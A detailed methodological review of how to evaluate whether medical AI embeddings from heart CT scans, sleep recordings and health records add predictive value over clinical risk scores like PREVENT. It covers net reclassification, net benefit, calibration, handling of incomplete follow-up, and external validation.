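Pencina and others replied to Hilden and Gerds in *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models* (2014). As the title suggests, they would keep the two measures but require the models to be well calibrated. In the example above, recalibrating the new model would restore the old predictions and bring the NRI back to zero.

The 2026 American Heart Association criteria, which Pencina co-wrote, drop the continuous NRI. Khan and colleagues explain that it reflects only how strongly a marker is associated with the outcome. They still recommend the categorical NRI at a threshold that doctors use, with separate figures for people with and without events. If no such threshold exists, they recommend using the cohort's event rate. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* also includes the categorical NRI in its recommended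 steps, followed by an analysis of net benefit.

The separate figures are useful because moving a future heart attack patient into treatment has very different consequences from sparing a healthy person treatment. The summed NRI adds the two proportions without weighting them for this difference.

### Net benefit at a treatment threshold

Net benefit weighs the two kinds of error explicitly. It is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, per person assessed:

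net benefit = TP/n − [t/(1 − t)] × FP/n

Here TP is the number of people above the threshold who have the event, FP is the number above it who don't, and t is the threshold. The threshold determines the weight given to false positives. Recommending treatment at 7.5% risk implicitly means accepting about 12 unnecessary treatments for each person who would have had an event, so each false positive counts as 0.075/0.925 = 0.081 of a true positive. When follow-up is censored, researchers estimate TP and FP from survival curves instead of counting them.

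Take 1,000 adults with stage 1 hypertension, for whom 7.5% is the PREVENT-CVD threshold for medication, and suppose 70 of them will have an event within ten years. Let the score have an AUC of 0.75, and add an embedding equivalent to the marker in the first table, which raises the AUC to 0.764. If both models are well calibrated, the normal model gives these figures:

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per 1,000 |
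|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 70 | 930 | −5.4 |
| Treat by the score | 46 | 269 | 24.2 |
| Treat by the score and embedding | 47 | 261 | 25.8 |

Per 1,000 people, the embedding identifies one more person who will have an event and spares eight others unnecessary treatment. Together these are worth 1 + 8 × 0.081 = 1.6 true positives. Treating everyone is worse than treating nobody because the threshold is slightly above the average risk.

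The categorical NRI for the same change is 1/70 + 8/930 = 0.023. The gain in net benefit, 1.6 true positives, is also about 0.023 of the 70 events here. When the threshold equals the event rate, the NRI is exactly the gain in net benefit divided by the event rate, and Khan and colleagues defend the NRI at that threshold for this reason.

The NRI uses the wrong weight when the event rate differs from the treatment threshold. Only 1.9% of women in the UK Biobank had an event under PREVENT's definition. At a threshold of 7.5%, a categorical NRI in that group would give each false positive a weight of 0.019 instead of 0.081, which would allow about four times as much unnecessary treatment as the guideline does.

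A model with a high AUC can still add little net benefit over treating everyone. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women it had an AUC of 0.91. At the usual threshold of 10%, its net benefit was 0.44, but their counts imply a net benefit of 0.43 for giving every woman the more extensive operation. A model has little room to improve on that because nearly half the women had cancer and a 10% threshold means counting a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

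#### The cost of the extra data

Net benefit, as defined above, leaves out the cost of collecting the data. Dividing 1 by the gain in net benefit gives the test tradeoff, which is the number of people who must have the new test for each additional true positive, after accounting for false positives. For a gain of 1.6 per 1,000, that is about 600 people.

Suppose the embedding needs a home sleep recording that costs $200. Each additional true positive then costs about $120,000. If the medication prevents a quarter of events among people correctly selected for treatment, the recordings cost about $480,000 per event prevented. An embedding of blood tests that the clinic already runs could have the same ΔC and cost almost nothing.

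Clinics can reduce the cost by testing only people near the 7.5% threshold. In this example, about 270 of the 1,000 people have a score between 5% and 10%. Limiting the recordings to them would keep almost nine-tenths of the gain, because the embedding seldom moves anyone else across the threshold. The test tradeoff would fall from about 600 to 190, and the cost per additional true positive would fall to $38,000.

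The gain in net benefit varies between populations because the number of people near the threshold varies. A research cohort of healthy volunteers, for example, may contain few such people. McGeechan (2014) recommends weighting the study's participants to match the distribution of risk among the people who would have the test.

A test with a favourable test tradeoff may still not be the best use of the money. Khan and colleagues note that American analysts commonly accept treatments costing $100,000 to $150,000 per added year of life in good health, but no agreed limit exists for a biomarker. A marker may also save money by directing an expensive drug to the people who gain most from it. Khan and colleagues cite a modelling study of GLP-1 drugs, used for diabetes and obesity, in which doctors would have to treat 79 people with high coronary calcium to prevent one cardiovascular event, compared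 with 237 people without any.

#### When the better-ranked model loses

The embedding's gain of 1.6 depends on good calibration. Suppose the combined model keeps its AUC of 0.764, but its predicted odds are all half or twice what they should be:

| Model | AUC | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, well calibrated | 0.750 | 46 | 269 | 24.2 |
| Score and embedding, well calibrated | 0.764 | 47 | 261 | 25.8 |
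| Score and embedding, odds halved | 0.764 | 28 | 96 | 20.2 |
| Score and embedding, odds doubled | 0.764 | 61 | 501 | 20.4 |

Compared with the score, the model that underestimates risk leaves 18 more people who will have an event untreated. The model that overestimates risk identifies 15 more of these people but leads to unnecessary treatment for 232 more people. Either error loses more than twice what the better ranking gained. An overestimate of about 45% would cancel the gain. In MESA, Framingham overestimated risk by about that much, and the pooled cohort equations overestimated it by more.

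Recalibrating the clinical score on local data would restore the lost benefit, so a fair comparison of net benefit should include the recalibrated score.

Calibration matters most near the treatment threshold. Khan and colleagues describe a validation of the pooled cohort equations in REGARDS, a large US cohort. Calibration was poor overall but good for predicted risks between 5% and 7.5%, where doctors were deciding about statins. Errors at higher predicted risks would have changed few of those decisions, since people at 20% and 30% both qualify for treatment.

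Guidelines do not all use the same threshold, and patients may weigh side effects differently. Researchers therefore plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. The range should cover only thresholds that doctors might use. Chen and colleagues report that the CALLY index raised net benefit in the hospital at thresholds from 20% to 60%. But the outcome there was whether patients already had advanced disease, and they do not tie those thresholds to a particular treatment.

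### Guidance on what to report

Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 performance measures in their guidance for STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods for observational studies. They apply two standards. A measure should be proper, meaning that wrong risks are not expected to score better than the true ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the consequences of errors correctly. Of the 32 measures, 17 meet both.

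They recommend that every study report:

- the AUC
- a smoothed calibration plot
- net benefit, with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks in people with and without the event

Van Calster and colleagues call the NRI invalid because it is not proper. The difference in average predicted risk, which underlies the IDI, has the same flaw. The ADNEX model, for example, had underestimated the number of cancers. Recalibrating it improved every strictly proper measure but worsened most of the improper summaries of classification, so a researcher who relied on those summaries would have preferred the miscalibrated version.

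The guidance adds that proper overall measures such as the Brier score become more useful when comparing two models. It is meant for yes-or-no outcomes, but it says many of its principles should also hold for survival data. It also cites earlier advice to include at least 100 to 200 events, though comparing the calibration of two models often takes more.

Good results on all these measures would still leave a new marker partway through the evaluation that the American Heart Association set out in 2009. Narins (2023), in *Drawing First Blood*, lists its six phases:

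1. Proof of concept: the marker differs between people with and without the outcome.
2. Prospective validation: it predicts the outcome in people followed over time.
3. Incremental value: it adds to established clinical variables.
4. Clinical utility: it changes predicted risk enough to change the recommended treatment.
5. Clinical outcomes: patients do better in randomised trials when doctors use it.
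6. Cost-effectiveness: the improvement justifies the expense.

A C-index for an embedding alone is second-phase evidence, and ΔC over a clinical score is third-phase evidence. Net benefit is fourth-phase evidence, although calculating it requires assuming that doctors and patients would act on the predictions. Petroaie and colleagues observe that most marker studies stop at the third phase and that few reach a randomised trial.

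STOP-HF, an Irish trial that Khan and colleagues describe, tested screening with natriuretic peptides, which are blood markers of strain on the heart. Doctors gave patients with raised levels more intensive preventive care. Fewer people in the screened group developed heart failure or early weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber. A later analysis found the approach likely to be cost-effective at a limit of €30,000.

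## How the study population changes the comparison

An embedding can predict outcomes better than a clinical score in one group of patients and worse in another, even if neither model changes. Which one predicts better depends on how widely risk varies within the group, how long researchers follow the patients, and which treatments the patients receive. Results from CARDINAL, the heart-scan model, show how large these effects can be.

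### CARDINAL's design and results

Gabriel and colleagues collected heart CT scans that doctors had ordered at 11 Emory Healthcare sites in Atlanta between 2010 and 2023. They kept the earliest usable scan from each of 17,659 patients and used 12,370 for training, 1,768 for tuning and 3,521 for testing. The test patients were 56 years old on average and had a median follow-up of four years.

Gabriel and colleagues trained a network to estimate six measurements from each scan: the volumes of the heart, heart muscle, lungs and aorta, and the volume and score of the calcium in the coronary arteries. The network compressed each scan into an embedding of 1,024 numbers without using patients' outcomes. The researchers then froze the network and used the embeddings to fit classifiers that predicted events within 1, 3, 5 and 10 years, and a penalised Cox model that predicted the time to the first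 event. An event was a stroke, a heart attack, a procedure to open or bypass the coronary arteries, or death from any cause.

| Predictor | Ten-year AUC | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| CARDINAL embedding | 0.866 | 0.753 |
| Radiomics (70 shape measurements) | 0.826 | 0.687 |
| The six CT measurements | 0.793 | 0.672 |
| PREVENT-ASCVD | 0.665 | 0.622 |
| Coronary calcium score | 0.653 | 0.640 |

The embedding had a higher AUC than PREVENT, the calcium score, the six measurements and radiomics. The difference was statistically significant for all but radiomics (p = 0.249). The continuous NRI over radiomics was 0.551 (interval 0.272 to 0.856), but this measure can be large even when a model adds little.

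At one year, a model using both PREVENT-ASCVD and PREVENT-CVD had the highest AUC. This is weak evidence for PREVENT, because only 94 of the 17,659 patients had an event in the first year, and about 19 of them were in the test set.

### Two rules for incomplete follow-up

A patient scanned in 2020 can't yet have ten years of follow-up, so a classifier of ten-year events needs a rule for such people. Gabriel and colleagues tried two:

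- The complete-follow-up rule keeps people who had an event within ten years and people known to have gone ten years without one. It drops everyone else. This left 833 patients, of whom 493 (59%) had events.
- The assumed-healthy rule counts everyone without a recorded event as event-free. This kept all 17,659 patients, of whom 561 (3.2%) had events.

The AUCs in the table come from the complete-follow-up rule. Neither percentage is close to the real risk. If the average follow-up was about four years, 561 events amount to 0.8% of patients a year, or roughly 8% over ten years.

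A simple example shows how each rule distorts the risk. Suppose 1,000 people have heart scans, spread evenly over the 12.5 years before a study closes. Their ten-year risk is 10%, the events are spread evenly over the ten years, and nobody drops out:

| Method | People | Events | Estimated ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed-healthy rule | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Complete-follow-up rule | 240 | 60 | 25% |
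| Only people scanned at least ten years before the end | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Survival analysis | 1,000 | 60 | 10% |

The complete-follow-up rule also makes people with and without events differ in a way that has nothing to do with health. All 180 event-free people had their scans at least ten years before the study closed, but 40 of the 60 people with events had theirs more recently. A model that could tell only whether a scan was recent would have an AUC of

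(40/60) × 1 + (20/60) × 0.5 = 0.83

An embedding might well encode the age of a scan, because hospitals replace their scanners and change their settings. The Emory scans came from machines by five manufacturers. PREVENT's inputs don't include this information. We don't know how much it contributed to CARDINAL's 0.866, but researchers could find out by trying to predict the scan year from the embedding.

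CARDINAL's advantage was clearest at ten years. Gabriel and colleagues take this as a sign that the scans contain long-term information, and they argue that the assumed-healthy rule hides it by mislabelling people. They are right that the rule mislabels people, but selection under the complete-follow-up rule also grows with the horizon, as the share of patients with events rises from 1.3% at one year to 11% at five and 59% at ten. In the comparison with PREVENT-CVD, the ten-year NRI was 0.933 under the complete-follow-up rule and 0.073 under the assumed-healthy rule.

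In *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021) tested both rules on health records of people treated for depression. They built a dataset in which every patient had a known three-year outcome, then removed follow-up from the sickest 70% of the training patients. A model trained under the complete-follow-up rule had an AUC of 0.865 on its training data but only 0.592 on test patients with full follow-up. Models that kept everyone had AUCs of about 0.68 on the same test patients. The complete-follow-up rule had excluded most sick people without an event from the training data, so the model learned to recognise sick people.

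When patients left at random, the choice of rule hardly affected the AUC, but the complete-follow-up rule still led to overestimates of risk. Reps and colleagues advise against using that rule for either training or testing. By contrast, *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020), a study of 3.6 million English patients, reports that models using the assumed-healthy rule substantially underestimated cardiovascular risk.

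### How survival methods avoid the problem

Survival methods need neither rule, because they count each person until that person's follow-up ends. In the example above, they use all 1,000 people and give the correct risk of 10%.

The C-index compares a person who has an event with people still under observation at that moment, so the date of a scan gives no advantage by itself. A model that used only the scan date would have a C-index of 0.5 in the example. CARDINAL's C-index of 0.753 is therefore better evidence than its AUC of 0.866. Its lead over PREVENT-ASCVD is smaller on the C-index than on the AUC (0.131 versus 0.200), but its lead over radiomics is larger (0.066 versus 0.040).

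Even survival methods give biased results when the people who leave differ in risk from those who stay. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* describes HIV treatment programmes that did not trace missing patients. Those who disappeared had a median of 64 CD4 immune cells per microlitre, compared with 123 among those who stayed. Hospital records can have the opposite bias, since healthy people have less reason to come back.

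### Why a fixed score loses ground in a new setting

PREVENT's C-index of 0.622 at Emory is far below its medians for ASCVD in the original validation, 0.774 in women and 0.736 in men. According to *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, a score's C-index can fall in new patients because the coefficients are wrong for them or because these patients are more alike than the original ones.

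Case mix, meaning the range of patients in a study, can change the result even if every coefficient is right. Doctors often order a calcium scan when a risk score leaves the decision about statins open, so people with very low or very high scores are less likely to have one. If a score has an AUC of 0.75 in the general population and its spread is half as wide among scanned patients, its AUC in that group falls to 0.63 under the normal model used earlier. An embedding that is unrelated to the score and has an AUC of 0.68 would keep that AUC in both groups, so it would have a lower AUC than the score in the general population but a higher one among scanned patients.

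The outcome can also put a fixed score at a disadvantage. PREVENT was not designed to predict deaths from cancer or procedures on the coronary arteries, but Gabriel and colleagues counted both. Counting procedures complicates any study of heart scans, because a doctor who sees a lot of calcium may order further tests that lead to a procedure, in which case the scan helps cause the event it predicts. PREVENT is also meant for people without cardiovascular disease, but Gabriel and colleagues do not list earlier disease among their exclusions.

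A score can be of little use after a larger change of setting. *Application of predicting risk of cardiovascular disease events equations* tested PREVENT as a predictor of complications after chest surgery. The PREVENT ASCVD score was associated with angina in women, but in men the only association was a nonlinear one between the heart failure score and heart failure.

Treatment changes the relationship between risk factors and events. If doctors give statins to patients with high scores, some of the predicted heart attacks never happen, and the score appears to overestimate risk. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that PREVENT underestimated risk in people who were not taking statins, while the pooled cohort equations' estimates were closer to the observed risk. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the patient's risk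 without treatment, but a model fitted to both treated and untreated people does not estimate that risk.

An embedding model fitted locally adapts to the study's patients and outcome. CARDINAL's classifiers and Cox models were trained on 12,370 patients from the same hospitals as the test patients, to predict the same outcome used in testing. The comparison used the existing PREVENT score without refitting it. A Cox model fitted to PREVENT's inputs in the same training patients would show how much of the 0.131 lead comes from the scans.

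### Deaths from other causes

Predicted risks come out too high when a Cox model treats deaths from other causes as ordinary censoring. If cardiovascular events occur at a constant rate a and other deaths at a constant rate b, the real risk by time t is

risk = a/(a + b) × [1 − exp(−(a + b)t)]

| | Cardiovascular events per year | Other deaths per year | Ten-year risk, ignoring other deaths | Real ten-year risk |
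|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2.0% | 5.0% | 18.1% | 14.4% |
| Person B | 1.8% | 1.0% | 16.5% | 15.7% |

Ignoring deaths from other causes overestimates cardiovascular risk and can rank two people in the wrong order. The effect is largest in old or sick populations. *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* explains that SCORE2 and PREVENT both adjust for these deaths. An embedding model should also adjust for them if researchers want to compare its predicted risks with those from SCORE2 or PREVENT.

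Gabriel and colleagues avoided competing deaths by counting every death as an event, so their outcome mixes heart disease with all other causes of death. A scan that shows the lungs may help predict some of those other deaths, which would be useful but would not be evidence of better cardiovascular prediction.

### Recalibration

A score can rank people about equally well within two groups even when its calibration differs widely between them. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups reports C-indices of 0.764 for White and 0.748 for Korean Americans, but calibration ratios of 0.84 and 1.39, where 1 is perfect. Multiplying every prediction by the same number could not correct both groups, so researchers need to check calibration within each group even after recalibrating the whole cohort.

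A score developed in the same country as the study population can be less well calibrated than one developed elsewhere. In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, the Chinese score, China-PAR, overestimated risk in Chinese women by 48%, while the pooled cohort equations (PCE) overestimated it by 15% and PREVENT underestimated it by 3%.

Recalibration also depends on using the right population. Gabriel and colleagues recalibrated CARDINAL's ten-year predictions and lowered the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.148, but they did so under the complete-follow-up rule, where 59% of patients had events. If the real risk among all scanned patients is about 8%, and selection depended only on whether people had an event, a recalibrated prediction of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 6%. A doctor would need to correct for this before comparing the model's output with a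 treatment threshold.

### PREVENT and the older equations in Baltimore

*Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (Downie, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compared PREVENT with the pooled cohort equations in a population very different from the one used to develop PREVENT. The study, HANDLS, recruited Black and White adults aged 30 to 64 from Baltimore neighbourhoods, with equal attention to people above and below a poverty line. Of the 1,998 people in the analysis, 56% were Black and 48% smoked, compared with 9% and 6% in the PREVENT development data.

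| Group | Cardiovascular deaths in ten years | PREVENT's AUC | Pooled cohort equations' AUC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Black participants | 37 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| White participants | 18 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

PREVENT ranked people by risk more accurately than the older equations in both groups, even though the older equations use race and PREVENT does not. It also performed well in a population that its developers had barely sampled. Its AUC was about 0.67 at Emory, where doctors had selected the patients for a scan.

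PREVENT's C-index was 0.06 higher than that of the older equations, at least six times the difference its developers found. But with only 55 deaths, the p-value implies a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.11, so the true difference could be close to the developers' 0.01. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* found similar C-indices for the two scores in 298,276 patients.

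The outcome may also have favoured PREVENT. Downie and colleagues counted only cardiovascular deaths because they had no reliable dates for non-fatal events. These deaths include those from heart failure, which PREVENT predicts but the pooled cohort equations do not. The age range had less influence. The pooled cohort equations start at age 40, so the researchers entered everyone younger as 40, but PREVENT still led by 0.06 (0.73 against 0.67) when they excluded those people.

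The researchers could not assess calibration because both scores predict fatal and non-fatal events together, and the study did not include non-fatal events. They did account for competing deaths, which mattered because 163 of the 218 deaths within ten years were from other causes.

The study also tested whether social circumstances would improve PREVENT's predictions. Unemployed people died of cardiovascular disease at 3.4 times the rate of employed people with the same PREVENT risk. But adding employment status raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, not a significant difference (p = 0.12).

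### Volunteers and missing data

Many embedding results come from UK Biobank. Only about one in 20 people invited to join did so, and those who joined were healthier and better off than the British population. In HANDLS, by contrast, about three-quarters of those invited completed the first visit.

Volunteers have fewer events, so a published score tends to overestimate their risk. They are also harder to rank, because they differ less from one another in smoking and poverty and because the Biobank enrolled only people aged about 40 to 69. This may explain why PREVENT ranked Biobank participants less well than the people in its original validation. An embedding model fitted to these healthy volunteers may predict risks that are too low for patients in an ordinary clinic.

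Missing inputs narrow the population further. Gabriel and colleagues calculated PREVENT only for patients who had every required measurement from the six months before the scan. For the fixed-horizon comparisons, they tested all the models on these same patients. This makes the comparison fair but limits the result to people whose doctors had recently ordered blood tests. Those people may not be typical. In HANDLS, people excluded for missing data had a ten-year risk of cardiovascular death of 3.5%, compared with 2.8% for those in the analysis.

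A scan-based embedding needs no blood test, so it can be used for patients who lack the blood results a clinical risk score requires. A comparison restricted to complete records cannot measure this advantage. Researchers could include everyone and fill in the missing inputs as a clinic would, for example with older results. They should report this comparison separately, because the risk score may perform worse only because its inputs are poor.

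### External validation of both models

Gabriel and colleagues tested CARDINAL on new patients but not in a new place. Their test patients shared hospitals, scanners and doctors with the training patients, so the embedding model was on familiar ground and PREVENT was not. Testing both models elsewhere removes this advantage:

1. Fix every part of the embedding model, including the image processing, the network, the coefficients and the baseline survival.
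2. Calculate the clinical score from its published equation.
3. Apply both to the same new patients, with the same outcome and follow-up.
4. Recalibrate or refit both models in the same way, and report the results before and after.

The third step shows which model transfers better to a new population, and the fourth shows which would be better after local adjustment. CARDINAL's developers could partly test this by holding out one of their 11 sites, though all the sites belong to one health system.

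Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, ran a test of this kind on BEHRT, a transformer that predicts disease from the sequence of diagnoses, drugs and tests in a health record. They trained it on the outcome instead of using a frozen embedding. They also refitted QRISK3 to the same English patients, so both models had the benefit of local data. Then they tested versions trained without three northern regions on patients from those regions:

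| Five-year outcome | BEHRT, familiar regions | QRISK3, familiar regions | BEHRT, new regions | QRISK3, new regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.954 | 0.895 | 0.909 | 0.883 |
| Stroke | 0.957 | 0.874 | 0.932 | 0.865 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.951 | 0.838 | 0.929 | 0.830 |

BEHRT had a higher AUC than QRISK3 everywhere, but its AUC fell more. For heart failure, its lead shrank from 0.059 to 0.026. Li and colleagues also tested the models on later years, and all of them performed worse the further those years were from the training period. Retraining with recent data kept the AUCs stable but did little to improve calibration where the rate of disease had changed.

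The leads may still be too large, because Li and colleagues used the complete-follow-up rule, which cut the heart failure cohort from 3.0 million people to 955,000. They accept that this makes the cohort less representative but argue that the comparison is still valid because all the models were tested on the same patients. Reps and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt this, since a flexible model may be better at learning which patients tend to leave the data.

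One external test is not enough either. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* tested a model of recovery from brain haemorrhage in many separate cohorts. The model's C-statistic averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. A team with only one of those cohorts could have concluded that the model was useless or excellent, depending on the cohort.

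### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask for

Two sets of guidance cover these problems. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what a paper should report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether the study is sound.

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items for any study that develops or tests a prediction model. Several bear directly on the study population:

- the treatments people received and how the analysis handled them
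- how the researchers dealt with missing data, and why they left any out
- the number of people with and without the outcome, and the length of follow-up
- differences between the development and test data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors
- any recalibration or other updating, with the results afterwards
- performance with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups
- the full model, as a formula or code, so that others can test it

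*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) contains 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool, describes it as checking whether the data are representative, whether predictors would be available when a doctor needs them, and whether the analysis leaked information. Readers also judge applicability, meaning whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use. An unbiased study of referred patients could still provide little evidence about people in general practice.

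Gabriel and colleagues state that they followed both sets of guidance, and they report their follow-up rules, event counts and missing-data policy in enough detail for readers to see the problems described here. But their main results give only the spread across five trained models for AUCs and C-indices, without confidence intervals. TRIPOD+AI is also incomplete for comparisons with clinical scores, because it covers how researchers compared models and whether they updated any, but not whether each model was fitted to local data or designed for the outcome under study.

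## Results across sleep, imaging, health-record and molecular models

Researchers claimed to improve on clinical risk scores long before embeddings existed. In 2009, Ioanna Tzoulaki and colleagues reviewed 79 articles that tested new predictors against the Framingham score. Most reported an improvement, but most also had flaws in design, analysis or reporting that cast doubt on that result. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for clinical prediction. On average, machine learning performed better in the comparisons with a high risk of bias but not in those with a low risk.

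Most of the models in the second review used tables of clinical measurements, which a regression already uses well. Sleep recordings and protein assays contain information that no clinical score includes, so the newer models have more room to improve on those scores. The improvement in published studies depends on the type of data and the strength of the comparator the researchers chose.

### Sleep recordings

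SleepFM analyzes polysomnography, the overnight recording of brain waves, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing in sleep clinics. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) pretrained it on recordings from about 48,000 people without using their diagnoses. The network learned to match each type of signal with the others from the same five minutes, such as breathing with heartbeat and brain waves.

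The researchers then froze this network and trained a smaller one on patients of the Stanford Sleep Clinic, whose health records supplied the diagnoses. The smaller network condenses the whole night's recording into 128 numbers, adds the patient's age and sex, and predicts the risk of 1,041 conditions at once.

In 5,019 test recordings, SleepFM had a C-index of at least 0.75 for 130 conditions. The C-index was 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death, 0.81 for heart attack and 0.78 for stroke. These figures are hard to interpret by themselves because the clinic's patients ranged in age from 2 to 96, and age alone ranks many pairs of patients correctly. The p-values for the 130 conditions appear to come only from tests of whether the model beat chance.

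#### Gains over demographics

Thapa and colleagues used two comparators. One was a small neural network on age, sex, BMI and race or ethnicity. The other was an end-to-end model with the same architecture as SleepFM, which they trained from scratch on the recordings, age and sex. The table shows six-year AUCs, averaged over the conditions in each category:

| Category | Demographics | End-to-end model | SleepFM without age and sex | SleepFM with age and sex |
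|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Neurological | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Blood | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Respiratory | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Musculoskeletal | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Tumours | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The full model outperformed the demographic model in all 14 categories, by 0.03 to 0.10. For tumours, the sleep embedding without age and sex only matched the demographic model. Replacing the small network on top of the embedding with a linear model barely changed the results, so the useful information was already in the embedding.

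SleepFM's C-index for death was 0.84 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.87), compared with 0.79 (0.75 to 0.82) for demographics, based on 224 deaths. The paper gives no interval for the difference of 0.05. Even if the correlation between the two estimates were only 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.017, so the gain is probably real.

Figures for individual conditions come from the preprint, *A Multimodal Sleep Foundation Model Developed with 500K Hours of Sleep Recordings* (Thapa, Kjær and colleagues, 2025), which lists the conditions for which SleepFM had a C-index above 0.75 and a clear lead over demographics. The list includes leads as small as 0.05 but omits several of the conditions that SleepFM predicts best: Alzheimer's disease (0.91), Parkinson's disease (0.89), prostate cancer (0.89) and breast cancer (0.87). Age and sex probably predict these conditions almost as well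 as SleepFM does.

Some of the largest improvements are estimated from very few cases. For senile dementia, SleepFM scored 0.99 and the demographics baseline scored 0.87, but the baseline's interval runs from 0.75 to 0.96. By the Hanley–McNeil approximation, an interval that wide implies only about 20 cases.

#### A demographic model that made poor use of age

Other large leads may come from a weak baseline. For developmental delays, SleepFM had a C-index of 0.80 and the demographic model 0.58. Doctors usually diagnose these delays in childhood, and the cohort included both children and adults. If a fifth of the patients were children and all the cases were among them, a model that simply ranked every child above every adult would have

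C = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

The demographic model used each patient's age as an input but performed far worse. For failure to thrive in childhood, it reached only 0.44, which is below chance, although the interval was wide. It apparently failed to learn that the patients at risk were young.

SleepFM can estimate age from a sleep recording with an average error of 7.3 years. Part of its lead on childhood conditions may therefore come from better use of age rather than new information about health. Comparing it with a demographic model that allows a separate risk for each age group would test this.

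#### Cancers and other conditions of one sex

Thapa and colleagues do not state that they restricted conditions such as prostate cancer to one sex, and their results strongly suggest that they did not. About 60% of the test patients were men. If a C-index for a women's condition includes both sexes, a model that knows only sex will score

C = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

For a men's condition, the same calculation gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. The demographic model's C-indices are very close to these values:

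| Condition | Sex alone (calculated) | Demographics | End-to-end model | SleepFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female infertility | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Uterine fibroids | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cervicitis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Uterine polyps | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Male infertility | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

This pattern would be very unlikely if the researchers had scored each condition in one sex only. It also suggests again that the demographic model learned little from age, which strongly affects infertility. The end-to-end model did about as well as SleepFM on these conditions, so pretraining added almost nothing to their prediction.

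The test set was 40% women, so SleepFM's 0.89 for prostate cancer corresponds to about 0.82 among men. This is slightly higher than the earlier estimate, which assumed equal numbers of men and women. For breast cancer, the overall 0.87 corresponds to about 0.67 among women. Age still contributes to both within-sex figures.

#### What the end-to-end comparison shows

The end-to-end model's average score in each category was within 0.02 of the demographics baseline's. Although it had access to the same recordings as SleepFM, it apparently learned little from them beyond what age and sex provide. SleepFM's lead over it is good evidence that pretraining helps a network of this size use sleep data.

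The benefit was largest when few patients had known outcomes. With a tenth of the training data, SleepFM predicted selected conditions at Stanford better than the demographic model did with half of it. But the end-to-end model shared SleepFM's architecture, and a design better suited to training from scratch might have narrowed the gap with SleepFM.

#### Diagnoses soon after the recording

Thapa and colleagues counted a diagnosis as new if it first appeared in the record more than seven days after the sleep study. Patients come to a sleep clinic because they or their doctors suspect something is wrong. If a doctor was already investigating a patient's heart failure and recorded the diagnosis two weeks later, predicting it still counts as a success. Leaving out diagnoses from the first year after the sleep study would be a simple check.

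#### Later patients and another cohort

The researchers held out recordings made at the same clinic from 2020 onwards as a separate test. According to the preprint, the C-index remained high for death (0.82) and heart failure (0.80), but fell from 0.78 to 0.67 for stroke and from 0.79 to 0.70 for chronic kidney disease. The later patients had shorter follow-up, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but these drops are larger than most of the gains over demographics.

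They also used the Sleep Heart Health Study, a US cohort of people aged 40 and over that had played no part in pretraining. Here they fitted the prediction model again on 3,291 participants and tested it on another 2,000:

| Outcome | Events | SleepFM's C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death | 128 | 0.86 |
| Congestive heart failure | 190 | 0.83 |
| Stroke | 95 | 0.81 |
| Heart attack | 103 | 0.75 |
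| Angina | 704 | 0.73 |

SleepFM beat the demographic model for five of the six outcomes examined, which shows that its embedding carries over to new recordings. The comparison does not test whether a finished SleepFM risk model would work in a new clinic, because the coefficients were estimated in the same cohort that the test patients came from.

Thapa and colleagues did not compare SleepFM with PREVENT, Framingham or any other clinical score. The Sleep Heart Health Study would have suited this comparison because it was designed to study the cardiovascular effects of disordered breathing during sleep. It is therefore still unknown whether a night's recording improves on predictions from blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history.

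#### Risk groups from a second sleep model

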